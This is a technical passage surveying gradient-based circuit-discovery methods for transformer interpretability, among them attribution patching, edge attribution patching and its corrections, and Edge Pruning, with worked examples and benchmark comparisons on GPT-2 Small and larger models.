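L(e_corrupted) − L(e_clean) ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · g

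Here g is the gradient of L with respect to e on the clean run. The estimate is exact if L changes linearly as e moves from its clean value to its corrupted one.

For example, suppose a head contributes (2, 1) to the query input of a later head on the clean prompt and (0.5, 2) on the corrupted prompt, and the gradient at that input is (0.8, −0.2). The score is

(0.5 − 2, 2 − 1) · (0.8, −0.2) = −1.2 − 0.2 = −1.4

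so corrupting this edge should lower the logit difference by about 1.4. In GPT-2 Small the vectors have 768 entries instead of two, and there is one vector for each token position, so the score also adds up the positions.

This version starts from the clean run, so it estimates the effect of noising. Nanda's post starts from the corrupted run and moves towards the clean activation, which estimates the effect of denoising. The formula has the same form but uses the gradient from the corrupted run, so the two estimates can differ.

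### Why three passes are enough

Two forward passes, one on each prompt, record what every part outputs. A backward pass from L on the clean run then computes the gradients. All the edges into one input share a gradient, because that input is the sum of the outputs of earlier parts, and adding a small vector to the sum has the same effect on L whichever part the vector came from.

Suppose a second head contributes (1, 0) to the same query input on the clean prompt and (1, 0.5) on the corrupted one. Its score is (0, 0.5) · (0.8, −0.2) = −0.1, and computing it requires no additional pass through the model.

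GPT-2 Small has 157 possible senders (the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs) and 445 inputs that can receive from them (three for each head, one for each MLP and one for the final output). The forward passes give one difference for each sender, and the backward pass gives one gradient for each input. A matrix multiplication then produces the dot product for all 69,865 pairs. Only 32,491 of these pairs are edges, because in the rest the sender comes too late in the model to affect the receiver.

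A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes about as much as four forward passes in total. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, patching every head at each of 100 token positions would take 120,000 forward passes. Nanda therefore estimates a speed-up of 30,000 times. He admits that this comparison is somewhat unfair, since a researcher could patch whole layers first and split up only the important ones.

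Nanda's post already included the edge version, which he tried on IOI. The scores linked S-inhibition head 8.6 to an induction head and a duplicate token head through its value input, and to several name movers through their queries. Wang and colleagues had traced these connections by hand. Nanda did not turn the scores into a search algorithm, but he suggested they might help ACDC.

### The 2019 score with a different baseline

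Attribution patching is closely related to the head importance score of Michel and colleagues. When Conmy and colleagues adapted that score as a baseline for ACDC, they replaced zero with the corrupted activation, so that a head with gate ξ outputs

ξa + (1 − ξ)a′

where a is its clean output and a′ its corrupted one. The derivative of this with respect to ξ is a − a′, so by the chain rule the derivative of L is (a − a′) · g. The score uses the absolute value of this, and Conmy and colleagues note in an appendix that it is equivalent to attribution patching "up to the absolute value sign".

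Changing the baseline can change a head's score a lot. If a head outputs (2, −1) where the gradient is (0.3, 0.1), it scores 0.5 against a baseline of zero, but only 0.06 against its output on the corrupted prompt, (1.8, −1). Most of its output is the same on both prompts, so that part doesn't depend on the information under study.

Conmy and colleagues applied this score only to nodes, yet it beat ACDC on IOI when both used logit difference. Later in 2023, Syed and colleagues extended the score to edges. They began with a hackathon prototype that combined attribution patching with ACDC, and Conmy, one of the three authors, advised scoring edges instead of nodes.

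### When a straight line is a good approximation

Nanda compared his estimates with exact patching on IOI in GPT-2 Small. They agreed well for the outputs of individual heads and for their queries, keys and values, but poorly for the first MLP and for the whole residual stream.

Nanda attributed part of the trouble with the residual stream to the rescaling that each layer applies before reading it. If a patch doubled every number in the stream, the rescaling would cancel the change, so the gradient in that direction is zero. A single head's output is usually small compared with the stream and points in a nearly unrelated direction, so patching it leaves the rescaling factor almost constant. Replacing the whole stream is a much larger change, which the gradient at the starting point predicts poorly. Because patching one edge is a very small change, he thought a linear estimate was even more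 plausible for edges.

Gradient scores can be misleading even for small changes if a later step is saturated. An attention weight close to 0 barely responds to a slight change in the query, so the gradient is small and the edge looks unimportant, but a larger change may raise the weight to nearly 1. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) warns of the same problem for any activation whose gradient is close to zero on the clean run. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to non-linear steps after the patched part of the network.

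The estimate also ignores interactions, because a gradient measures the effect of changing one thing while everything else stays fixed. Exact patching of one part at a time has a similar weakness, so Nanda argues that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching fails too. He recommends using attribution patching to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then check with exact patching. False negatives are then worse than false positives, which only lead to an extra test, because researchers may never examine a part that the estimate missed.

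### Edge attribution patching against ACDC

Syed and colleagues turned the edge scores into a search algorithm called edge attribution patching (EAP):

1. Compute the absolute score of every edge, averaged over a set of prompt pairs.
2. Sort the edges by score and keep the top k.

"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" compared EAP with ACDC on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, using the published circuit for each task as ground truth. The paper ran EAP with each task's own metric, and ran ACDC separately with that metric and with KL divergence. EAP had the highest AUC on IOI and Greater-Than, while ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on Docstring. Averaged over the three tasks, EAP's AUC was the highest.

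On IOI, the scores clearly separated edges in the answer key from the rest. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.140 for edges in the key and 0.008 for the others, and only six edges outside the key scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. The signs before taking absolute values also made sense. Corrupting an edge from a negative name mover raised the estimated logit difference by 0.31 on average, while corrupting one from a name mover lowered it by 0.09.

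EAP takes absolute values, so it can keep both edges that raise the metric and edges that lower it. ACDC with logit difference discards the negative name movers, which probably explains some of EAP's lead over it on IOI. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ACDC variant that counts changes in either direction did even worse on IOI.

In the 2023 version of their paper, Syed and colleagues wrongly state that the number of forward passes ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of nodes. The version published in 2024 omits this claim. The number of passes grows with the number of edges, which is roughly proportional to the square of the number of nodes. Doubling GPT-2 Small to 24 layers would double its heads and MLPs and multiply its edges by about 4.1, from 32,491 to 134,245. *Beyond Patching* (2026) correctly states that exact patching takes a number of passes proportional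 to the number of edges, while EAP takes a small constant number.

### Poor estimates but useful circuits

EAP approximates the kind of test that ACDC carries out exactly, so its better overall performance is surprising. To see whether EAP's estimates were very accurate, Syed and colleagues compared them with exact patching on Docstring, which they chose because its model is small. Patching every edge of GPT-2 Small took too much compute, so the accuracy of the estimates remains unknown on the two tasks where EAP outperformed ACDC.

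On Docstring, the EAP scores agreed weakly with the exact effects. A straight-line fit to the scores explained only 27 per cent of the variation in those effects (R² = 0.27). The line had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues take to suggest that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

The slope doesn't support that conclusion. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is √0.27, or 0.52, so the ratio must be about 1.02, which means the exact effects varied about as much as the estimates. The slope is low because the two are only moderately correlated. A line fitted to predict EAP scores from exact effects would have a slope of about 0.51, and the same reasoning would then suggest that EAP makes effects look half as large as they are.

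EAP greatly overestimated the effects of some edges. To investigate these outliers, Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation on each edge from its clean value to its corrupted one and measured the logit difference along the way. The curves were concave, so the slope at the clean end was steeper than the average slope. For example, suppose the change in logit difference is 4λ − 3λ², where λ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (corrupted). The initial slope is 4, so EAP predicts a change of 4, but the actual change is 1.

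They suggested an explanation for the curves but did not test it. The additional outliers they plotted were edges from the model's embedding. Halfway between two prompts, such an edge carries a mixture of two words' embeddings, which the model never receives in normal use. Nanda had already guessed that attribution patching would work very badly at the embedding, for a similar reason.

This accounts for some of the inaccuracy, but it doesn't explain why the circuits were still good. One likely reason is that EAP uses only the order of the scores. If the cut-off is 0.5, an edge with a true effect of 1.5 stays in the circuit whether EAP scores it at 1 or at 3. A few extreme scores can also lower R² considerably while changing the ranking of only a few edges. The scores measured on Docstring fit this explanation. Edges in the answer key had a mean score of −0.68 (standard deviation 0.81), compared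 with 0.02 (standard deviation 0.21) for the others, so large errors need not mix the two groups completely. But Syed and colleagues did not report how well the two methods agreed on the ranking, or how well they agreed without the outliers.

Some errors may also bring EAP closer to the answer key. Exact patching of a single edge can miss redundant parts that human researchers included. In his IOI experiment, Nanda noticed that backup heads could receive large estimated effects even though their actual response cancelled out over the full step from one prompt to the other. He called this "a feature not a bug", since it draws attention to heads that exact patching would overlook. Nobody has shown that this happened on Docstring, where the answer key is a poor standard because the circuit it describes fails at the task.

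*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) points out that even accurate estimates of each part's effect do not guarantee a faithful circuit, because testing a circuit changes many parts together. EAP scores each edge with the rest of the model intact and does not measure the effect of removing all the low-scoring edges at once.

### Why KL divergence gives every edge a score of zero

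EAP can't use KL divergence in the way that ACDC does. If P is the full model's distribution and Q is the altered model's, the derivative of the divergence with respect to the logit of any token is

Q(token) − P(token)

On the clean run nothing has been altered, so Q equals P and all these derivatives are zero. The backward pass starts from them, so every gradient inside the model is also zero, and so is every edge's score. The gradients must be zero because the divergence is never negative and equals zero on the clean run, which makes the clean run a minimum.

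In the small model used to illustrate ACDC, deleting one edge gave a divergence of 0.0002 and deleting another gave 0.483, yet the slope of the divergence at the clean run is zero for both. The zero slope doesn't affect ACDC, because it makes the full change and measures the result.

Logit difference avoids this problem because its derivative is 1 for the right name's logit and −1 for the wrong one's, whatever the model predicts. This is why Syed and colleagues used the tasks' own measures. The head importance scores in the earlier comparison should also all be zero under KL divergence, according to the formula in Conmy and colleagues' appendix, so the results with the task measures are better evidence of how well that method works.

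The gradient of the divergence is generally not zero at other points, such as the corrupted run, and later methods make use of this.

### Running ACDC on what remains

EAP overestimates some edges, so a high score doesn't prove that an edge matters. ACDC can remove an edge that scores high only because the curve is steep at the clean end. This is probably why, on Docstring, running ACDC on the edges EAP kept matched the answer key better than EAP alone.

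The comparison gives the combined method some advantage. Syed and colleagues varied the thresholds of both algorithms, so the combined method had many more chances to match the key than EAP had with its single cut-off. They also tested the combined method only on Docstring, where ACDC with KL divergence was already the better method.

Kramár and colleagues similarly recommend using attribution patching as a filter before exact patching. Exact patching can correct false positives, but it can't restore an edge that the filter has removed. They therefore focused on why attribution patching gives some important parts a score near zero.

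## Correcting the errors of gradient scores

Attribution patching predicts the effect of a large change from the slope at a single point. An important edge can therefore score near zero if the curve is flat at that point, or if the edge raises the output by one route and lowers it by another. From 2024 onwards, researchers proposed corrections, most of which keep EAP's procedure but replace the gradient with something more informative.

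### Flat slopes and integrated gradients

Suppose the output depends on an activation x as L(x) = min(x, 1), and x is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching x lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true change is −1. But L saturates at x = 1, so its gradient at x = 2 is 0 and the estimated change is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 for scoring a network's inputs and Hao and colleagues later applied to attention heads, averages the gradient over the whole path between the two values. Here the gradient is 0 on half of the path and 1 on the other half. The average is 0.5 and the score is −2 × 0.5 = −1, which is correct. For a single activation this always works, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. A program has to approximate the average with m points:

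score = (x_corrupted − x_clean) × average gradient at x_corrupted + (k/m)(x_clean − x_corrupted), for k = 1 to m

With five steps, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradients there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4, so the score is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8. With m = 1, the only point is the clean one, and the method reduces to attribution patching.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov applied this to edges in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in m proportions and runs the model on each blend. It averages the gradients at each component's input across the blends, then multiplies them by the same differences in output that EAP uses. All edges share one set of blends, so using five blends takes about five times as long as EAP. Unlike EAP, EAP-IG can use KL divergence as its metric.

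Blending the embeddings changes the whole network at once, whereas patching an edge changes only that edge. EAP-IG is therefore not guaranteed to find an edge's true effect, however many steps it takes. Marks and colleagues (2024) proposed a variant that blends the sending part's own clean and corrupted outputs. It has to treat the embedding, each layer's heads and each MLP separately, because blending an early part's output would disturb the later ones. With 12 layers, GPT-2 Small has 25 of these groups, so five steps take 125 passes instead of 5. In tests by Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, the variant's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's.

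A simpler alternative, which averages only the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs, did nearly as well as EAP-IG, which clearly beat it on just one of six tasks. The simpler method gives exactly −1 on min(x, 1), but it would fail on a curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

### More faithful circuits without better estimates

The six tasks, all on GPT-2 Small, were IOI, Greater-Than, gendered pronouns, naming a capital's country, subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are") and hypernymy, or naming a category ("diamonds, and other" should continue with "gems"). Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov scored every edge with EAP, EAP-IG and exact activation patching. They then built each circuit backwards from the output, repeatedly adding the edge with the highest absolute score among those leading into the circuit so far. On their scale, a circuit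 with a faithfulness of 1 matches the full model's performance on clean prompts, and one with a faithfulness of 0 matches its performance on corrupted prompts.

EAP did worst on subject–verb agreement, where its circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. Pruning removed everything from its 100-edge and 200-edge circuits because no part of them had a path from the input. EAP had scored the edge from the embedding to the first MLP too low, although the task depends on that edge. On the capitals task, EAP-IG's circuits were at least 0.2 more faithful than EAP's at every size, and on Greater-Than the gap was around 0.1 for small circuits. On IOI with logit difference, faithfulness levelled off near 0.6 for both methods, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

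EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects on every task, higher than EAP's. But its errors were about as large as EAP's, and its ranking of all the edges was further from the exact ranking. EAP-IG agreed better with exact patching only on roughly the top 50 edges. Most edges have little effect, so a method can rank them badly and still return a good circuit.

These experiments also showed why overlap with a known circuit is a poor substitute for faithfulness: measuring overlap gives every part equal weight, but a circuit can fail because one essential edge is missing. The smallest EAP circuit for IOI that contained 90 per cent of the hand-traced circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached 51 per cent.

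Comparisons between tasks gave a similar result. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov ran each task's circuit on the other tasks and found that node overlap predicted faithfulness well on average (a correlation of 0.86). Much of that correlation comes from pairs of circuits that share almost all or almost none of their nodes. The circuits for hypernymy and capitals had an overlap of 0.58, measured as shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit. The hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on hypernymy. Overlap can't show this difference because it is the same in both directions.

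A circuit can be faithful even if it omits important heads. On hypernymy, a 2,000-edge EAP-IG circuit chosen with KL divergence was fully faithful, while no circuit based on exact patching scores was nearly as faithful. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov warn that the EAP-IG circuit may have been so faithful because it left out important heads that lower the model's score.

### Choosing a path that avoids flat regions

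With only five steps along a straight path, some can fall where the gradient is close to zero and add little to the score. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, examined one IOI edge and found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. Their method instead chooses the path step by step, each time moving the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output towards its output on the corrupted prompt. It then averages the gradients along the path, as EAP-IG does.

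Finding each direction takes an additional forward and backward pass. With GPT-2 Small and circuits of 2.5 per cent of the edges (about 812), the results were:

| Method | IOI faithfulness (%) | IOI time (s) | Greater-Than faithfulness (%) | Greater-Than time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9 | 12.6 | 96.3 | 11.7 |
| EAP-IG | 62.4 | 49.7 | 97.6 | 44.3 |
| EAP-GP | 80.1 | 232.5 | 99.8 | 210.7 |

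EAP-GP's large gain on IOI doesn't come from a more exact integral. Integrating along a curved path requires multiplying each gradient by the movement at that step. EAP-GP instead multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference, so its score isn't guaranteed to approach the true change as the number of steps grows. In some cases, taking more than five steps made the circuits less faithful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the path becomes unstable near the corrupted activation.

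### Recomputing attention

Attention weights are a common source of saturation. A head uses the softmax function to convert its attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If a head divides its attention between two words and the first word's score is higher by 6, the first word gets a weight of 0.998. If the corrupted query changes that difference from 6 to −2, the weight falls to 0.119, a change of −0.88, but the slope at the clean point predicts a change of only −0.02.

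Kramár and colleagues removed this error with AtP\*. For each query or key, they calculate exactly what the attention weights would be after the patch, then multiply the change in weights by the gradient with respect to the weights. They still use a linear approximation for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

### Effects that cancel

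The second change in AtP\* deals with parts whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimated total is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, and the head appears to have no effect.

GradDrop, the remedy in AtP\*, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a four-layer model where the indirect route runs only through layer 2, blocking layer 2 gives an estimate of 1.0 and blocking any other layer gives 0. The final score is 1/3, which is too high, but the head no longer looks irrelevant. GPT-2 Small would need 12 further backward passes.

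Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\* on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored attention components and single neurons at each token position, not edges. Since exact patching can expose false positives, they counted the forward passes needed to find and verify the components with the largest effects. The alternatives included patching components one by one, patching random subsets, and patching blocks of components before searching inside the influential ones. Plain attribution patching outperformed all of these, and AtP\* did even better. AtP\* was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text.

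On a factual-recall prompt, recomputing attention produced most of the improvement for attention components, while GradDrop recovered the most important neurons that plain attribution patching had missed. For two of the three worst misses, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which is consistent with an indirect effect nearly cancelling it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have occurred between indirect routes. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to vary from prompt to prompt.

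The AtP\* paper also introduces a way to estimate what AtP\* still misses. This check sets aside the highest-scoring parts of the model, patches random subsets of the rest, and uses the results to calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any remaining part.

Effects can also cancel between token positions. EAP sums an edge's scores over all positions before taking the absolute value, so a positive score at one position can offset a negative one at another. Summing can also overrate an edge that has small scores at many positions. An edge that scores 0.2 at each of 15 positions gets a total of 3 and outranks an edge that scores 2 at the one position where it matters.

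*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* measured both errors on IOI in GPT-2 Small. Taking the absolute values of scores before summing them across positions replaced 17.1 per cent of the top 1 per cent of edges, whereas changing only the sample of prompts replaced 3.9 per cent. Ranking edges by their highest score at any position, rather than their total, replaced 17.5 per cent.

That paper corrects this by giving every position its own edges. This also requires edges between positions, which run through the attention heads. To score one of these, the method patches a single query, key or value, recomputes the head's output exactly and multiplies the change in output by the gradient there. As in AtP\*, the softmax no longer causes an error.

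Prompts of different lengths create a difficulty because the fifth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in the next. The solution was to have a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, divide the prompts into labelled spans, so that "War" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject of their sentences. These labels worked about as well as human ones when the language model also received a list of the tokens with large gradients.

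On GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B, circuits that specify positions needed far fewer edges to reproduce the full model's top prediction than circuits that don't. Some of that saving is expected, because a circuit without positions must include an edge at every position or at none. The method requires every prompt to have the same spans in the same order. Scores can still cancel, because the formula adds signed scores within a span and averages them over prompts.

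### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Another group of corrections changes how the gradient passes back through certain operations. The cost stays close to EAP's.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaced the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, the method Voita and colleagues had used to rank heads. In practice, this is a backward pass that treats some quantities as constants. One is the factor by which each layer rescales the residual stream. Another is Φ(x), the factor between 0 and 1 by which GELU, the MLP's activation function, multiplies its input x. The pass treats attention weights similarly.

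Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP improved on attribution patching most for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where Nanda had also found attribution patching unreliable. The circuits of learned features they found with RelP for subject–verb agreement were about as faithful as those found with integrated gradients, which requires more computation.

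The rule for attention treats the attention weights as constants, so no gradient reaches the queries and keys that produced them, and every edge into a query or key scores zero. This is a serious drawback for tracing edges. In the IOI circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads act through such edges by changing the queries of the name movers.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the gradient through attention but modifies it to handle heads that read the same information from two places. Suppose three words have attention scores of 4, 4 and 0, and the first two carry a value of 1 while the third carries 0. The attention weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the head outputs 0.99. Removing the first word shifts its weight to the second, so the output is still 0.98. Removing both words reduces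 the output to 0, so the head acts as an OR gate.

The gradient has the same blind spot. With s for the attention weights and g for the output's gradient with respect to each weight, the gradient for the score of word j is

s_j × (sum over the other words k of s_k × (g_j − g_k))

Two words with the same effect contribute nothing to each other's gradient, because g_j − g_k is zero. Only the third word contributes to the first word's gradient, which is therefore 0.495 × 0.009 = 0.0045. Edin and colleagues' method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), flattens the weights before computing this gradient. Halving the scores to 2, 2 and 0 gives weights of 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the formula gives 0.030, more than six times as much.

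GIM also holds the rescaling factor constant, as RelP does, and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Edin and colleagues justify the halving with an example in which a query is 4X, a key is 5X and their product is 20X². If X goes from 3 to 0, the product falls by 180. The gradient predicts a fall of 360, so halving it gives the correct value.

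However, this depends on the corrupted value being 0. If X goes from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100. The gradient gives a slight overestimate of 120, but halving it gives 60, which is much too low. Corrupted prompts usually resemble the clean ones, so many patches may be closer to this case.

The evidence on GIM is mixed. Edin and colleagues report that it achieves state-of-the-art results on the circuit track of the MIB benchmark. But Zhang and Wang compared its scores with the exact effects of individual parts and found them significantly less accurate than those from plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 settings. The two results are compatible because GIM is designed to estimate what happens when several parts change together, and a circuit test changes many parts at once.

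### Adding the curvature

The next term after the slope in a Taylor series is the curvature. Zhang and Wang add it to the estimate:

effect ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. In the earlier example of a concave curve, 4λ − 3λ², the slope alone gave an estimate of 4 instead of 1. The second derivative is −6, so the correction is −3 and the new estimate is exactly 1. The correction doesn't help on min(x, 1), because the slope and curvature are both zero at x = 2. A multi-step version divides the patch into smaller changes and recomputes the slope and curvature at each one.

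The correction has to use the curvature of the whole downstream network. For MLP neurons, this was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Zhang and Wang conclude that earlier fixes such as AtP\* are incomplete because they correct only the operation next to the patch. However, their main comparison did not include AtP\*, which recomputes attention exactly instead of using local curvature.

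The figures below are average errors on the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Plain gradient | Curvature, 1 step | Curvature, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
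| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – |

On Pythia-410M, the patch was so large that a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. On factual recall, every method left large errors. The integrated gradients here follow one head's path at a time, so they should reach the exact effect with enough steps, but ten steps were far too few for Gemma.

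The correction moved some heads much higher in the ranking. In GPT-2 Small, the previous-token head 4.11 has the seventh-largest effect on IOI, but attribution patching ranked it 27th without the correction and 12th with it.

This accuracy takes a lot of computation, because each part needs its own curvature calculation. On models with 8 billion parameters or more, the single-step version took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task, while integrated gradients would have taken about 25 GPU-days. Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the parts whose curvature term is large compared with their first estimate. On GPT-2 Small, this kept 97 per cent of the improvement with 28 per cent of the computation. But selecting those parts already requires computing the curvature term, after which the single-step correction is only an addition. Selective correction should therefore help mainly with the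 multi-step version.

### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* estimates the error from a sample rather than deriving it from theory. On a given prompt, the errors of many neurons tend to have the same sign. The method patches a small, representative group of neurons exactly, takes their median error and adds it to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. It uses the remaining compute to exactly patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

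For example, if four sampled errors are −0.03, −0.02, −0.02 and 0.40, the median is −0.02. The mean is about 0.08, which has the wrong sign for most neurons.

With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17 to 26 per cent lower than when the same computing time was used only to verify the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. Basing the shift on the errors of the highest-scoring neurons gave worse results than no shift in eight of nine settings. The shift also does little to improve the ranking, because both approaches already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate can't change their order either, unless they are ranked by absolute value.

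A head's gradient score is often wrong in the same way on many prompts, so a second version measures the errors on some prompts and uses them to correct the head's average score on the others. On factual recall, this reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79 per cent in two Qwen models. On IOI it raised the error by 52 per cent in one of them, probably because the measured cases were unrepresentative. Where the correction helps, it saves more computation than the measurements require after an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts.

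### What separate scores leave out

The exact patching scores on GPT-2 Small had no approximation error, but the circuits built from them were not clearly better than EAP-IG's on the Greater-Than or capitals tasks. Scores computed for each edge separately, even exact ones, don't capture how edges interact when a faithfulness test corrupts them together.

Suppose a component multiplies two inputs, a and b, which are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting either input lowers the output by 1, so the separate effects add up to a drop of 2, but corrupting both lowers the output by only 1. With an OR gate such as max(a, b), each separate effect is 0, so a search would discard both edges even if it measured each effect perfectly.

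A second-order term for the pair supplies the product's missing +1. Zhang and Wang leave such terms out because every pair of parts would need one. GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs, and larger groups can also interact. GIM accounts for some of these interactions, such as those between words competing for the same head's attention, but it has no general way to detect two heads in different layers that can replace each other.

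All of these corrections also depend on the corrupted prompt, so even a perfectly estimated effect is relative to that prompt. *Beyond Patching* avoids this dependence by scoring parts according to the gradient directions that paraphrases of a prompt share.

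## Learned masks over edges

Training many gates together can account for interactions between edges, which scores computed for one edge at a time miss. Conmy and colleagues had trained gates on nodes as a baseline for ACDC. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar and colleagues introduced Edge Pruning, which puts the gates on edges instead.

### How Edge Pruning works

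In an ordinary transformer, every part reads the same running sum. This no longer works once each edge has its own gate. Suppose part A outputs 5 and part B outputs 2, while on the corrupted prompt they output 3 and 6. If a later part C keeps its edge from A but loses its edge from B, its input should be 5 + 6 = 11. If part D does the opposite, its input should be 3 + 2 = 5. Neither number can be worked out from the two sums, 7 and 9. Edge Pruning therefore keeps the outputs of all earlier parts in a list, and each part adds up its own mixture:

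input = sum over earlier parts of [z × (current output) + (1 − z) × (corrupted output)]

Here z is the gate on the edge from that earlier part. With z = 0.25, the edge from A carries 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.5. Training repeats four steps with the model's own weights frozen:

1. Run the corrupted prompt through the full model and store every part's output.
2. Draw a value for each gate from the hard concrete distribution.
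3. Run the clean prompt, building each part's input from the formula above.
4. Compute the KL divergence from the full model's output, add a sparsity penalty, and update the gates by gradient descent.

Unlike EAP, Edge Pruning can use KL divergence. The gradient of KL divergence is zero in the intact model, where EAP computes it, but during Edge Pruning's training some gates are partly closed, so the output already differs from the full model's.

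The penalty has the form Wang, Wohlwend and Lei used in 2019 to steer a model towards a target size. On GPT-2 Small, the target share of removed edges rises from 0 to its final value over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Runs tend to settle slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues often set it above 100 per cent. No run can reach such a target, so the penalty continues to favour removing edges.

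High sparsity was hard to reach with edge gates alone. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore added a gate for each sending component and multiplied it by the gates on that component's outgoing edges, so that training could remove all of those edges at once.

After training, the program rounds every gate to 0 or 1. It picks the threshold, usually between 0.2 and 0.8, so that the share of gates rounded up equals the average gate value. Rounding changes any gate that was still partly open, so the final circuit can differ slightly from the network that training optimised.

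The list of separate outputs takes a lot of memory. By the last layer of GPT-2 Small, it holds 157 vectors per token instead of the ordinary model's single sum, plus another 157 for the corrupted prompt. Larger models have more parts and longer vectors, so Bhaskar and colleagues had to spread the training over several GPUs.

### Comparisons on GPT-2 Small

Earlier researchers had usually tested circuits on the same prompts they used to find them. Bhaskar and colleagues kept separate test prompts and compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on four tasks. Edge Pruning was about as faithful as the others for large circuits, and slightly more faithful for small ones, on gendered pronouns and on IOI with a single sentence template. It was clearly more faithful on Greater-Than and on IOI with 30 templates, where its circuit with 1.2 per cent of the edges was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with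 3.2 per cent. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that testing edges one at a time, or using a linear estimate, is good enough for the simpler tasks.

They also varied the number of IOI prompts used for the search. All the circuits below keep about 3.4 per cent of the edges, and each run used one H100, a data-centre GPU:

| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time (s) | KL, 400 prompts | Time (s) | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time (s) |
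|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 | 0.88 | 40,759 | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 | 3.66 | 43 | 3.78 | 12,260 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 | 0.22 | 2,931 | 0.20 | 3,042 |

At the speed ACDC runs on 400 prompts, it would take about four months to process 100,000. Edge Pruning's running time hardly changes with the size of the dataset because the number of training steps is fixed. It processes 32 prompts per step and 96,000 per run, so it uses each prompt about 480 times when the dataset has 200 prompts, and most prompts once when it has 100,000. EAP is about 130 times faster than Edge Pruning on the 200-prompt dataset, but the circuits it finds don't improve with more prompts.

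Some of Edge Pruning's lead is expected because it trains on the same KL divergence that the table reports. But it also had the best task performance on all four tasks. The comparison leaves out EAP-IG, which appeared at about the same time and would have been a stronger gradient baseline than EAP.

### Compiled models and CodeLlama-13B

Tracr compiles code into small transformers, so the correct circuit is known. Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on two of these transformers, one that computes the share of x's seen so far and one that reverses a list. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation. ACDC had already done this, so the test shows that Edge Pruning can find a correct circuit, but not that it does so better than ACDC.

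The larger demonstration was on CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model with about 3.87 million edges. Its task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". Bhaskar and colleagues searched for one circuit when the prompt gave an instruction and another when it gave three solved examples, then tested each circuit on both kinds of prompt:

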